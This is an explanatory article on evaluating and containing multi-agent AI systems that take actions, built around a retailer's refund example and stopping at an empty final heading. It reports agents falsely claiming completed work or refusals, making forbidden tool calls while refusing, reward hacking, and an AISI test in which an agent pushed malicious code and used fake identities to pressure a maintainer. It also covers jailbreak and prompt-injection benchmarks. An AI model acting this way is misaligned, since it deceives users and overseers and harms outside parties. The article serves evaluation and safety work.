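# Evaluating and containing multi-agent AI systems whose actions have side effects

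## What changes when an AI system acts instead of answering?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that some of its outputs become actions, such as sending an email, transferring money or deleting a row from a database. A multi-agent system has two or more agents that delegate work to one another, exchange messages or share resources such as files and accounts. An engineer may have connected them on purpose, or they may just edit the same documents. Companies already use agents to write code, process forms and answer customers. Anyone who runs such a system needs both to evaluate it, which means learning what it does, and to contain it, which means limiting which systems, data and people its actions can reach.

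An agent is harder to evaluate and contain than a chatbot because much of what it does is change other systems rather than produce text for somebody to read.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a short structured request to run a program outside the model. The request contains the tool's name and the arguments to run it with. If the model returns a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats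 until the model returns a message instead.

The model's request has no effect until the harness runs it, and that gap is the natural place for a check. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, note that the harness can hold approval checkpoints for this purpose. Results also feed back into the loop. If a search returns the wrong customer, the wrong customer stays in the prompt at the steps that follow, which is how mistakes come to compound, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. (Anthropic is the company that makes the Claude models.)

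Bolin defines a "turn" as everything between a user's message and the agent's reply, which can include hundreds of tool calls. A step is one tool call or one message by an agent. The two are easy to confuse because people who want human approval at "every turn" mean a human decision at every step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, follows this policy by default, requiring the user to approve each action manually.

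How much of this machinery a system needs to count as an agent is partly a matter of taste. Reid and colleagues call a system an agent only if it has a loop. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, in the earlier *AI Agents That Matter*, prefer a spectrum, on which a system is more agentic if it uses more tools, pursues more complex goals or needs less supervision. Adding a plugin to a chatbot therefore makes it more agentic. For side effects, the simpler question is whether any of the tools can change something.

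### Who reads it first

External state is everything outside the model that a tool call can change, including files, records, balances, access rights, and what people know. A side effect is any change an action makes to external state, whether or not the task required it.

When a chatbot gives a bad answer, a person can usually doubt it, check it, or do nothing before it causes harm. This protection is far from perfect, since people do follow bad advice, but it is built into the question-and-answer format. An agent's actions lack this protection. For example, when an agent issues a refund, the refund has already gone through by the time anyone reads the message announcing it.

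An agent's final message may be false. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its run by telling the user that the flight is booked. The outcome, meaning the final state of the environment, is whether a reservation exists in the database. To find out how the agent got there, someone has to read the trajectory, which is the full ordered record of the run's steps and their results.

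Timing matters just as much for human oversight. *Human in the loop* is a loose phrase, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agentic AI, lists some of the people it can cover: one who sets the goal, one who approves a plan, one who confirms a transaction, one who watches a stream of activity, one who investigates afterwards. If the agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the survey classes the exchange as "notification rather than control". A human checkpoint is therefore a narrower thing. It is a point where the system stops until a person approves, changes or refuses the next action. (Programmers also use "checkpoint" for a saved copy of a program's state, which is unrelated.)

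### Three agents and one refund

A retailer might run three agents for customer support. The first reads support tickets. The second looks up and edits customer records and can issue refunds. The third emails customers. A customer writes that the shop charged her $80 twice for one order. She adds that she seems to have two accounts and wants only one. The agents might handle her request as follows.

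| Step | Agent | Action | Change outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tickets | Opens the new ticket | None |
| 2 | Tickets | Reads earlier tickets from the same address | None |
| 3 | Tickets | Sends the records agent a summary and a request | The records agent has a new task |
| 4 | Records | Searches for the email address, finds two records | None |
| 5 | Records | Opens the first record | None |
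| 6 | Records | Opens the second record | None |
| 7 | Records | Reads the payment history | None |
| 8 | Records | Reads the refund policy | None |
| 9 | Records | Refunds $80 | Money leaves the company |
| 10 | Records | Deletes the second record | A customer record disappears |
| 11 | Records | Sends the email agent a summary | The email agent has a new task |
| 12 | Email | Emails the customer | Someone outside the company has new information |

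Seven of the twelve steps are reads, two are messages between agents, and three change something the company or the customer would care about. Benchmark runs have a broadly similar mix. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) replayed 1,209 attack-free runs of an older Claude model, which contained 8,761 tool calls. A rule that stops everything except reads would have stopped roughly one in five of those calls.

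The three-agent arrangement is somewhat ahead of common practice. Reid and colleagues, who consulted industry representatives in mid-2026, found that companies rarely build agents to coordinate with one another. Systems for customer queries tend to have a router that hands the case, with all of its original context, to one specialist. The retailer's records agent gets only a summary of the ticket, so it depends more on the ticket agent having understood the customer.

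Suppose the two records belong to a mother and daughter who share an email address, and each of them bought the same $80 kettle. There was no double charge, so step 9 refunds a legitimate purchase, step 10 deletes a real customer's order history, and the email at step 12 reveals one woman's shopping to the other. Nothing in the run looks odd, because the tool call at step 10 has the same form whether or not the record is a duplicate, and the email is just as polite. If a support worker had given the ticket to a chatbot instead, it would have recommended a refund, a deletion and a reply, and she might have noticed the two first names before doing any of them.

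An action is reversible if the operator can restore the earlier state with the authority and records it already has. The retailer may be able to restore the deleted record if a backup exists. *CoAgent* (2026), a design for coordinating agents that work at the same time, treats payments and external mail as operations that cannot be reversed at all. The retailer can only compensate for these, which means taking a later action that offsets an effect without restoring the earlier state. It can ask for the $80 back and apologise for the email, but the mother will still know about the kettle. Waghmare and Sufi classify tools partly by this difference between restoring and compensating.

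### Learning what the agents do, and limiting what they reach

The retailer could evaluate its agents by running them on 200 invented tickets, including a few with shared addresses, against a copy of the database and counting the wrong refunds. This would give it some idea of how often the agents make mistakes, but it would not prevent a wrong refund on the first real ticket.

Containment, unlike evaluation, restricts what agents can do without measuring how often they make mistakes. The retailer could give the records agent credentials that cap refunds at $100, and let the email agent write only to addresses on file. These limits hold even if nobody has measured the agents' error rate. But they wouldn't have helped the mother and daughter, since they allow both an $80 refund and an email to an address on file.

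Most practical containment starts from least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) extends this principle to agents, saying that permissions should follow the current task and any increase in access should need explicit authorisation. A sandbox is a cruder control, meant to keep an agent's effects away from outside systems. The Singapore document cites Anthropic's reasoning that a sandbox for a coding agent has to isolate both the files and the network, because a compromised agent can use access to either one to escape the restrictions on the other.

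Testers need to contain an agent before they can evaluate it safely, because it still acts during a test. If they connect it to live accounts, the test can cause the damage they are looking for. More realistic tests also give them more to contain.

### The case for asking at a few steps

Someone still has to decide which actions an agent may take alone. In an everyday example from Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a user can let Claude read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends anyone an invitation.

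1. Nobody can fully judge an agent's effects from its text or from tests.
2. Containment can fail.
3. Human attention is limited.
4. **Therefore** the system should stop and ask a person at risk-bearing transitions, and need not ask at every other step.

A risk-bearing transition is a step after which harm may be hard to undo, or in which an agent gains authority or reaches new outside parties. In the retailer's run, the candidates are the refund, the deletion and the email. If the records agent lacked permission to delete records and obtained an administrator's password to get around that, obtaining the password would also count, even if the agent had not yet deleted anything.

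Each premise rules out a simpler policy. The first rules out testing the agents thoroughly and then releasing them without human involvement. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 30 countries back, concludes that pre-deployment evaluations often fail to predict real-world behaviour. Reading the tool calls as they come doesn't fill the gap. As the deletion at step 10 illustrates, a call's effect depends on which record it hits, and the call itself doesn't contain that information.

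The retailer can't rely on letting mistakes happen inside a sandbox and cleaning up later, because by the second premise containment isn't airtight. Sandboxing works only if it mediates all the relevant effects, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), and real products leave some out. IronClaw, one of the systems the paper covers, isolates the tools that an agent calls directly, but not those it reaches through a server for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. Bolin describes a similar division in Codex, where the sandbox applies to the built-in shell tool and tools from such servers must enforce their own limits. A sandbox that blocked the email at step 12 would also stop the work, because the email has to leave the company to be useful.

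The third premise is an objection to requiring approval for every step. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that oversight is hard in practice when agents and their subagents act at superhuman speed and scale. Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts on tasks with dozens of actions, a problem called approval fatigue. If the retailer handled a thousand such tickets a day, approving every step would mean 12,000 decisions, compared with 3,000 if the system asked only at the refund, the deletion and the email.

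Some versions of this conclusion require less than a checkpoint. Anthropic says effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action. A supervisor who watches the agents work and can press stop would meet that standard. The argument above requires the system to halt by itself and wait for her. The difference is large when a refund takes less than a second, because the refund could go through before she presses stop.

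The three premises are not quite enough to establish the conclusion. The risk-bearing steps must also be few, somebody (or some program) must recognise them in advance, and the person who gets the question must know enough to answer it. On the first condition, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions in a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its customers were irreversible, and gave an email to a customer as its example. Claude made those classifications from single calls out of context, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering. Irreversibility is also only part of what makes a transition risk-bearing, so the share of steps that would call for a person could well be higher, as it is in the retailer's run, where it is three in twelve.

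## Why is it not enough to grade the answer or the finished task?

To judge whether the retailer's agents handled a ticket well, an evaluator can grade their final message, the external state at the end of the run, or the trajectory. Any of these can look right after a run that went badly. Here are three ways the refund ticket might go wrong.

| What happened | Final message | State before and after | Trajectory |
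|---|---|---|---|
| The agents announced the $80 refund but never made it | Looks fine | Shows the failure | Shows the failure |
| The agents made the refund, but deleted the orders table on the way and restored it from a backup | Looks fine | Looks fine | Shows the failure |
| The agents deleted a duplicate record, and another program reacted by closing the customer's loyalty account | Looks fine | Shows the failure only if the evaluator recorded loyalty accounts | Looks fine |

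### The final message

Banerjee's *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, an engineering post from the software company Salesforce, opens with an agent that tells a customer it has issued a refund when it hasn't. The customer leaves satisfied, but the invoice is still open. The model generates both the tool call and the sentence announcing it, and nothing ensures that they match. Two runs with identical code and prompts can therefore end with the same sentence even though only one called the refund tool.

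*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea in which some agents' reports did not match the record of what they had done. One agent wrote in a welcome email that it had attached the staff handbook, but it had attached nothing. Another clicked the Pay button on a flight-booking site and reported seeing a message that the payment had gone through, but the last page the browser had returned still showed the payment form. The agent then added two flights to the user's calendar as confirmed and said that the booking was complete.

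The opposite mismatch occurs when an agent refuses a request in words but acts on it anyway. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave six models mock tools in six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals and finance, and asked for things the rules forbade. Most of the requests used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's safety training. They counted a run as a gap if the model attempted a forbidden tool call but its final message refused the request and revealed none of the planted personal data. In one case, the model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols, but it also called tools to query clinical data and export a document.

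Some runs used standing instructions that told the model to check that an action was authorised before making any call. Even then, the model refused but also made a forbidden call in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs, or about 5%. Someone who relies on refusals needs to know what share of them came with a forbidden call. Under the same cautious instructions, this share ranged from 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2. When the instructions encouraged tool use instead, it reached 79% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (211 of 266 refusals).

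These numbers probably make the behaviour look worse than it was. The scoring used the message after the last tool call, and in four of the six fields any call to a data tool counted as forbidden. So an agent that opened a file, saw that it was confidential and declined to pass it on would count as a gap. Cartagena and Teixeira reply that 167 of the 219 cases involved exactly one forbidden call, which they think is hard to explain as exploration. The tool descriptions did warn that the data was sensitive, which supports their view, but an agent that was exploring could also make one call and then refuse. Either way, nobody could tell from the final message that the agent had opened the records.

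*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a result that is harder to explain away, because on tasks that involve changing something, it checks for the change itself. Its benchmark, AgentAbstain, has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and refuse or ask on the other, where a single alteration to the request, the tools or the data makes it wrong to go ahead. It gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%.

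To score the tasks that call for restraint, a program checks whether the agent made any of the state-changing calls that the benchmark lists as critical. A second language model, acting as judge, reads the final message for a refusal or a question. Across all the models, the runs divided as follows:

- In 59.9% the agent held back and said so.
- In 17.8% it held back without saying so, which does no damage but leaves the user uninformed.
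- In 19.7% it went ahead and didn't refuse.
- In 2.6%, or 115 runs, it acted and then claimed to have refused.

A grader who read only the final messages would have passed the 115 cases in which a model acted before refusing, along with the genuine refusals. These cases make up about 4% of everything that reads as a refusal, but they are unevenly spread. On tasks that involve changing something, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acted before refusing in about one run in ten. In a typical case, seven different models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

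Liu and colleagues found that models were barely more careful when an action would change something. The judge classified 63% of responses as refusals on tasks that involved changes and 62% on tasks that asked only for information.

### Comparing the state before and after

To avoid relying on anything the agent wrote, an evaluator can copy the database before and after the run and compare the copies row by row. For the refund ticket, the comparison might show one new refund, one deleted customer record and one ticket whose status changed from open to resolved. The evaluator then checks these changes against the ones the task called for. In a test environment where nothing else is running, any difference between the copies must come from the agents.

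This catches the missing refund straight away, because the list has no refund on it. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, give a formal description of agent runs that also makes it easy to see what the method misses. They divide an agent's actions into reads, writes and messages to the user. If *E*ₜ is the state of the environment at step *t*, and *W*ₜ is whatever the agent writes at that step, then

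*E*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*E*ₜ, *W*ₜ),

where *T* is the rule by which writes change the state. Reads and messages don't appear in the equation. Two runs that start from the same state and make the same writes therefore end in the same state, even if one of the agents read fifty confidential records or told the customer something false. What the customer now knows is part of external state as well, but it isn't in a table that anyone can copy.

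In one scenario from the Singapore and Korea test, a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and also demands the supplier's name and prices, which the agent may not disclose. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models met every correctness criterion in all ten attempts each, but none of those 20 runs was fully safe. The safety criteria concern what the agent tells the customer, so checking the order database would not have revealed these failures.

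A before-and-after comparison also covers only two moments. If an agent deletes the orders table and restores it ten minutes later, the two copies match. During those ten minutes, the shop may have failed to take orders, or another agent may have read an empty table and told a customer that she had never bought anything.

Failed attempts also leave the state unchanged. In AgentAbstain, three models called a tool to transfer $5,000,000 in a task that called for restraint. The transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. A state comparison would treat these runs like runs in which the agent never tried.

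And the comparison covers only the places the evaluator recorded. If the retailer copies its customer and payment tables, it will find the refund and the deletion, but not a forwarding rule in an email account, a new access key, or a file of customer addresses left in a shared folder. The evaluator can add each of these once she has thought of it, but some places are hard to copy. Baek and colleagues ran most of the services in their test locally, with invented data, but used a real Slack workspace because they could not easily reproduce the chat program.

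### Reading the whole run

The trajectory fills many of these gaps because it records the reads of confidential data, the failed transfer, the deletion and later restoration, and the text of every email the agent sent. Its value for grading depends on how often it shows something that the finished work does not.

Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTS4D*, tested this on office work. They started with 76 tasks, each with a folder of files and a document or other product to deliver. From these they built 328 cases, each with one malicious instruction planted in a place such as an uploaded file, a web page or a tool description. Before any run, they listed the observable events that would count as unsafe in each case, including forbidden attempts that failed. They then ran every case once with each of 20 combinations of harness and model, for a total of 6,560 runs. They checked separately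 whether the agent had delivered the product and whether any of the unsafe events had occurred.

The checks found unsafe events in 4,461 runs (68%), and the agent still completed the task in 4,344 of these. Zhou and colleagues sorted the evidence by the stage of the run where it appeared, from reading the input to delivering the result. In 818 unsafe runs, no evidence appeared at delivery. The agent completed the task in 810 of these, so a reviewer who saw only the finished work would have passed nearly all 818.

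The 810 completions in 818 runs are less striking than they sound, because agents completed the task in 94% of all runs. Task completion gives almost no indication of whether a run was safe. The 818 are also only 18% of the unsafe runs, and a careful reader of the delivered result might have noticed a problem in many of the others. The sorting into stages followed fixed rules that no human reviewer had checked blind, and for some tasks the completion check required little more than a readable file. Every case contained an attack, so the 68% does not estimate the rate in ordinary use.

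Cao and colleagues studied customer service using τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer of an airline or a shop. They took runs that the benchmark had scored as successes and used a judge model to check the transcripts for faults such as broken rules, ignored preferences and invented data. Depending on the model and the domain, 27% to 78% of these successes had at least one fault. The stricter standard matters most for reliability. By the benchmark's own scoring, GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of the retail tasks. When only clean successes counted, no model got above 24%. The judge was GPT-5, which was also one of the three models under test, so I would not rely on the exact percentages, though the team did review 131 cases by hand.

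Transcripts can also show that a score is too low. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found from the logs of τ-bench's airline tasks that the benchmark had understated by nearly 50% agents' ability to succeed five times out of five. Cao and colleagues also found faults in the benchmark, including runs that succeeded by accident because of something the simulated customer did.

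A trajectory can also miss side effects, because it records only the agent's calls and what the tools returned. When the records agent deletes the duplicate, the tool returns "OK", but the deletion also closes the loyalty account in another program, which sends nothing back to the agent. The trajectory also misses what a script started by the agent does after the log ends.

The trajectory also contains the agent's own account of its actions, which a judge may believe. In a refund scenario from the Singapore and Korea test, the agent noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal the company's internal risk flags. It then sent the customer a message listing them, and afterwards recorded that it had not revealed them. Baek and colleagues conclude that a judge should go by what the agent sent rather than what it said it understood.

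### Writing down what should not happen

Even with a complete record, the evaluator needs a rule for deciding which lines in it are a problem. That rule is hard to write because no one can list every unwanted effect. The refund ticket calls for three effects: $80 back on the card, one account instead of two, and a confirmation email. But the agents could also refund the wrong card, change the delivery address, cancel a different order, sign the customer up for a newsletter, or give themselves permission to make larger refunds. This is the specification problem, and it affects the grading of both states and trajectories.

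One approach is to list the bad effects that seem most likely, as AgentS4D does. A run is then "safe" if it has adequate records and none of the listed events, so an agent that did some other kind of damage would pass.

The Singapore and Korean institutes wrote 5 to 15 deliberately narrow yes-or-no criteria for each task. For example, a judge would check whether any email disclosed an API key (a kind of password that programs use), rather than whether any email disclosed sensitive information. Narrow criteria leave a judge less room for interpretation, but an agent could email out some other secret without failing any of them unless the evaluator had listed that secret too.

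AgentAbstain has a small gap of the same kind. It requires an agent's tool calls and final message to agree, and this rule caught 98 of the 115 runs in which an agent acted and then claimed to have refused. The other 17, which passed, came from tasks that involved only a request for information. The benchmark listed no critical actions for those tasks and scored only the message.

The alternative is to list the permitted changes and count any other change as a failure. In CRMAgentBench, the Salesforce benchmark that Banerjee describes, a task passes only if the required changes happened, nothing else changed, and the agent used no forbidden tool. The evaluator no longer has to anticipate every kind of damage, at least within the data the benchmark records.

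This strictness can fail good solutions, because unexpected changes are sometimes improvements. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written, although its solution was better for the customer. Someone also has to work out the correct final state for every task in advance, which is feasible for 200 invented tickets. Live tickets have no answer key, and a retailer that had one would have little need for agents to work out what to do.

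The Singapore and Korea test gives some idea of how much an evaluator misses by checking only for the intended effects. It had 12 routine tasks and no attacker. Each institute built its own version of the test environment and ran three unnamed models ten times on every task. A judge model scored correctness and safety separately.

In Korea's runs, the models met 74% to 90% of the correctness criteria, but only 15% to 35% of the runs were both fully correct and fully safe. Unsafe behaviour doesn't explain the whole difference, because the higher figures are shares of criteria and the lower ones are shares of runs, and a run with a dozen criteria fails if it misses one. Singapore's runs did better, with 17% to 58% both fully correct and fully safe.

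Counting whole runs for both correctness and safety gives a fairer comparison. The two institutes' tables add up to 703 scored runs. The agent met every correctness criterion in 387 of them (55%), and in 189 (27%) it also met every safety criterion. This gap is smaller than the one between 90% and 15%, but even a perfect check of the finished task would have passed all 387 correct runs, about half of which failed at least one safety criterion.

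Agents can also look safe because they fail early. An agent that never sends an email can't leak anything in it. Baek and colleagues therefore marked a safety criterion as not applicable when the agent never reached the relevant action, and left it out of the safety score. For one model on one set of tasks, this applied to 19% of the safety criteria.

### Would better outcome checks be enough?

Anthropic advises people who build these tests that it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took. Tests that require particular tool calls in a particular order tend to break, because agents find valid routes that the designers hadn't thought of. Someone could extend this advice into a reply to most of the evidence above, arguing that the evaluators checked too little of the outcome. On this view, they wouldn't need to read transcripts if they also compared the outbox,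 the calendars, the access rights and the bank balance.

Checking the real state catches every case in which an agent claims work it never did, and it would find the cancelled flight no matter what the agent said afterwards. It would probably help with AgentS4D as well. Of the 810 completed runs with no evidence in the delivered result, 649 had evidence from tool use, contact with outside services or changes to stored data, and a wider state comparison would have found some of these. The remaining 161 had evidence only from earlier stages, such as planning, which a state comparison cannot detect. It is fair to question how much harm those runs did.

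The reply works less well for confidential reads and for failed attempts, such as the $5,000,000 transfer. To catch them, the evaluator has to count access logs and refused requests as part of the outcome. That may be a good idea, since a tool's owner may keep a more trustworthy log than the agent's harness does. But a log of everything the agent tried is a trajectory, so an evaluator who grades it is no longer grading only the outcome.

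Anthropic's objection to rigid tests applies to tests that prescribe a route, so it doesn't count against trajectory grading in general. A rule that the agent must never open an unrelated customer's record still leaves it free to solve the ticket in any other way. Anthropic also tells developers to read transcripts, and says it doesn't take a score at face value until someone has done so.

The comparison also comes after the run. That doesn't matter in a test, but in the live shop it is too late to stop the deletion.

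Anthropic's sample test for a refund combines several of these methods. It checks the final state for a resolved ticket and a processed refund, and the tool calls for an identity check, a refund of no more than $100 and a confirmation. A judge model scores the agent's empathy and the clarity of its explanation. If the retailer's agents added an identity check but otherwise handled the ticket from the mother and daughter's shared address as before, they would pass despite the wrong refund and the wrong deletion, because the mother is who she says she is, $80 is under the limit and the email is polite. The test could fail them only if whoever wrote it had known that there were two customers and two kettles.

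## Can tests show how agents will behave in live systems?

If the retailer tests its agents on a copy of the database, mistaken refunds lose no money, and the next run can start from a fresh copy. But the test leaves out customers' reactions, such as complaints. A test that moves real money includes real customers and consequences, and risks harming those customers.

### A model in place of the tools

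Building a working copy of every service takes time. ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues published in 2023, avoided most of that work by using a second language model to simulate the tools. When the agent calls a tool, the second model reads the call and makes up a plausible result without running any program. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-4 simulated 311 tools in 36 toolkits, and that testing took about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours in a real sandbox.

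ToolEmu's 144 test cases use harmless requests that leave out something important. A user might ask the agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery without saying enough to identify her. In its adversarial mode, the emulator uses notes on the missing information and what could go wrong to create a situation where the agent is likely to fail. Another model then scores the trajectory for safety and helpfulness.

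Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified were real risks. That figure doesn't cover the failures ToolEmu missed. An emulated tool also has no database behind it, so a record the agent deleted can reappear in a later search if the emulator doesn't account for the deletion.

Researchers still use the emulator. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) ran 12 models through its 144 cases to test whether it helps to tell an agent to quit when it can't rule out harm. With that instruction, Claude 4 Sonnet's average safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2 out of 3 and its helpfulness hardly changed, although it quit 72% of the cases. This is encouraging, but the emulator was set up to make the agents fail, so they gave up little by quitting. The retailer couldn't infer from these results how often the same instruction would make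 its agents abandon ordinary tickets.

Later work has taken two approaches. *SafeToolBench* (2025) has the model judge a plan before any tool runs, on the grounds that most high-risk tool calls, such as money transfers, are irreversible. This tests whether a model can spot a dangerous plan, but not what happens when the plan is carried out in a real system. Other evaluators, including Baek and colleagues, have replaced the improvising model with ordinary programs that store data.

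### Forecasts from real conversations

All of these simulations need someone to invent the tasks. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) instead use real conversations that users had with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, have the unreleased model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. After release, they make the same count on real traffic to see how accurate the forecast was.

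Across three GPT-5-series releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (getting a good score by a shortcut). The team predicted it in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations but found it in 35.2, about 21 times as many. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same, though they were more accurate for most of the behaviours whose rates had changed substantially.

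These were ChatGPT conversations, and the main forecasts left out traffic from the coding agent Codex. Agents are harder to forecast this way because an agent's reply depends on external state, which has usually changed since the original conversation. If the retailer replayed a March ticket in July, the customer might have moved house, or the shop might already have refunded her. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the real one. For agents, they had a model simulate the tools, much as ToolEmu does, and they call the results promising.

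### The British test on the live internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes in its *Incident Report* what happened in July 2026 when it gave agents access to the real internet. The agents had to solve a hacking challenge inside a simulated network, for example by finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. It allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous behaviour.

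In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created several fake identities to press the maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

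Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. A 95% Wilson interval, a standard way of allowing for chance in a small sample, puts the underlying rate between about 4.5% and 14.4%. But the 8.2% depends heavily on which models AISI ran. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Mythos 5, and the other used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
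|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The Wilson interval also assumes that the runs were independent, but one agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Some of the task instructions were also faulty. They prohibited use of the network that the intended solution required, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with these instructions. AISI says the faults don't explain everything, since in some runs an agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. The real uncertainty is therefore wider than the interval, but the published counts aren't enough to calculate by how much.

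The 8.2% and 21% rates come from configurations that AISI says are not commercially available, so they don't measure how often deployed products behave this way. AISI says it can't yet say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. A shop's support agent would normally have its filters on, narrower access and a task that doesn't involve breaking into anything. These differences suggest a much lower rate in ordinary use, but the test can't establish how much lower.

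The test does show that agents can behave this way without being asked to. AISI never instructed them to deceive people, but it hadn't told them not to either, because it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. The finding that matters for the retailer is that an agent may try whatever other access it has if it can't finish its task by permitted means.

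### Why nobody can run the same test twice

AISI can't check its figure by repeating the test exactly, partly because a model's output varies from run to run, as it does in any agent test. Anthropic notes that an agent with a 75% chance of succeeding on each attempt has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Evaluators can account for this variation by running the test many times, if every run starts from the same state. Anthropic advises giving each trial a clean environment. It found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the history that earlier trials had left in the code repository.

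A test on the live internet can't be fully reset. AISI and GitHub have removed what the agents left behind, but the maintainer now knows the trick, and other people have read about it. The retailer would have the same problem on a smaller scale. After one live run of the refund ticket, the customer has her $80 and an email, so a second run would start with a customer the shop has already refunded.

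Investigators can replay part of a run by restarting a model from a saved point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic did this, Mythos 5 began the attack on the GitHub project in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The attack was evidently not a fluke once the run had reached that point. But most runs may never reach it, so the 83% is not an estimate of how often the model would attack from a fresh start.

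AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. By October it was ready to resume most testing, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring of runs, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In November the Australian government told testers in *Securing AI testing environments* to limit agents' permissions, use credentials they can quickly revoke, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. These measures protect outsiders, but every connection a tester closes makes the test a little less like the conditions it is supposed to represent.

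### What a clean record still allows

Suppose the retailer runs 1,000 test tickets and the agents do nothing seriously harmful. If the chance of serious harm on each ticket is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The clean record therefore rules out rates above about 0.3% at 95% confidence, but a rate of 0.3% would mean about 300 harmful events in 100,000 tickets. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show whether it is.

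A handy approximation is that the upper bound is three divided by the number of clean runs.

| Independent runs with no event | Upper bound on the rate (95%) | Events in 100,000 tickets at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | About 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About 30 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | About 1 |

Whether 0.3% is good enough depends on the harm. If the agents sometimes refund $80 to the wrong person, the retailer will probably notice after a few cases, ask for the money back and fix the fault before all 300 errors happen. But if an agent emails a woman's new address to a violent ex-husband who still shares her account, the retailer can't take that back, and fixing the fault afterwards only helps other customers.

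For harm like that, the retailer needs to know the chance of at least one event over *N* tickets, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *p* is 0.3%, that chance is 95% over the first 1,000 live tickets, which a shop handling 1,000 tickets a day reaches on the first day. If *p* is one in 100,000, the chance is still 63% over the first 100,000 tickets, but a test of 1,000 runs would have only a 1% chance of revealing the fault.

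The bound is also weaker if the runs resemble one another. The retailer might reach 1,000 runs by writing 50 tickets and running each 20 times. If the agents treat a given ticket the same way every time, the retailer effectively has 50 observations, and the upper bound is about 5.8%.

The bound applies only to tickets like those in the test. Suppose 1% of live tickets come from customers who share an email address, but no test tickets do. If the agents mishandle half of those live tickets, they will get at least 0.5% of all live tickets wrong, which exceeds the 0.3% bound even though the bound was calculated correctly. Live conditions can also come to differ from the test later, for example when the shop changes its refund policy or customers learn which complaints get money fastest.

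### Models that suspect a test

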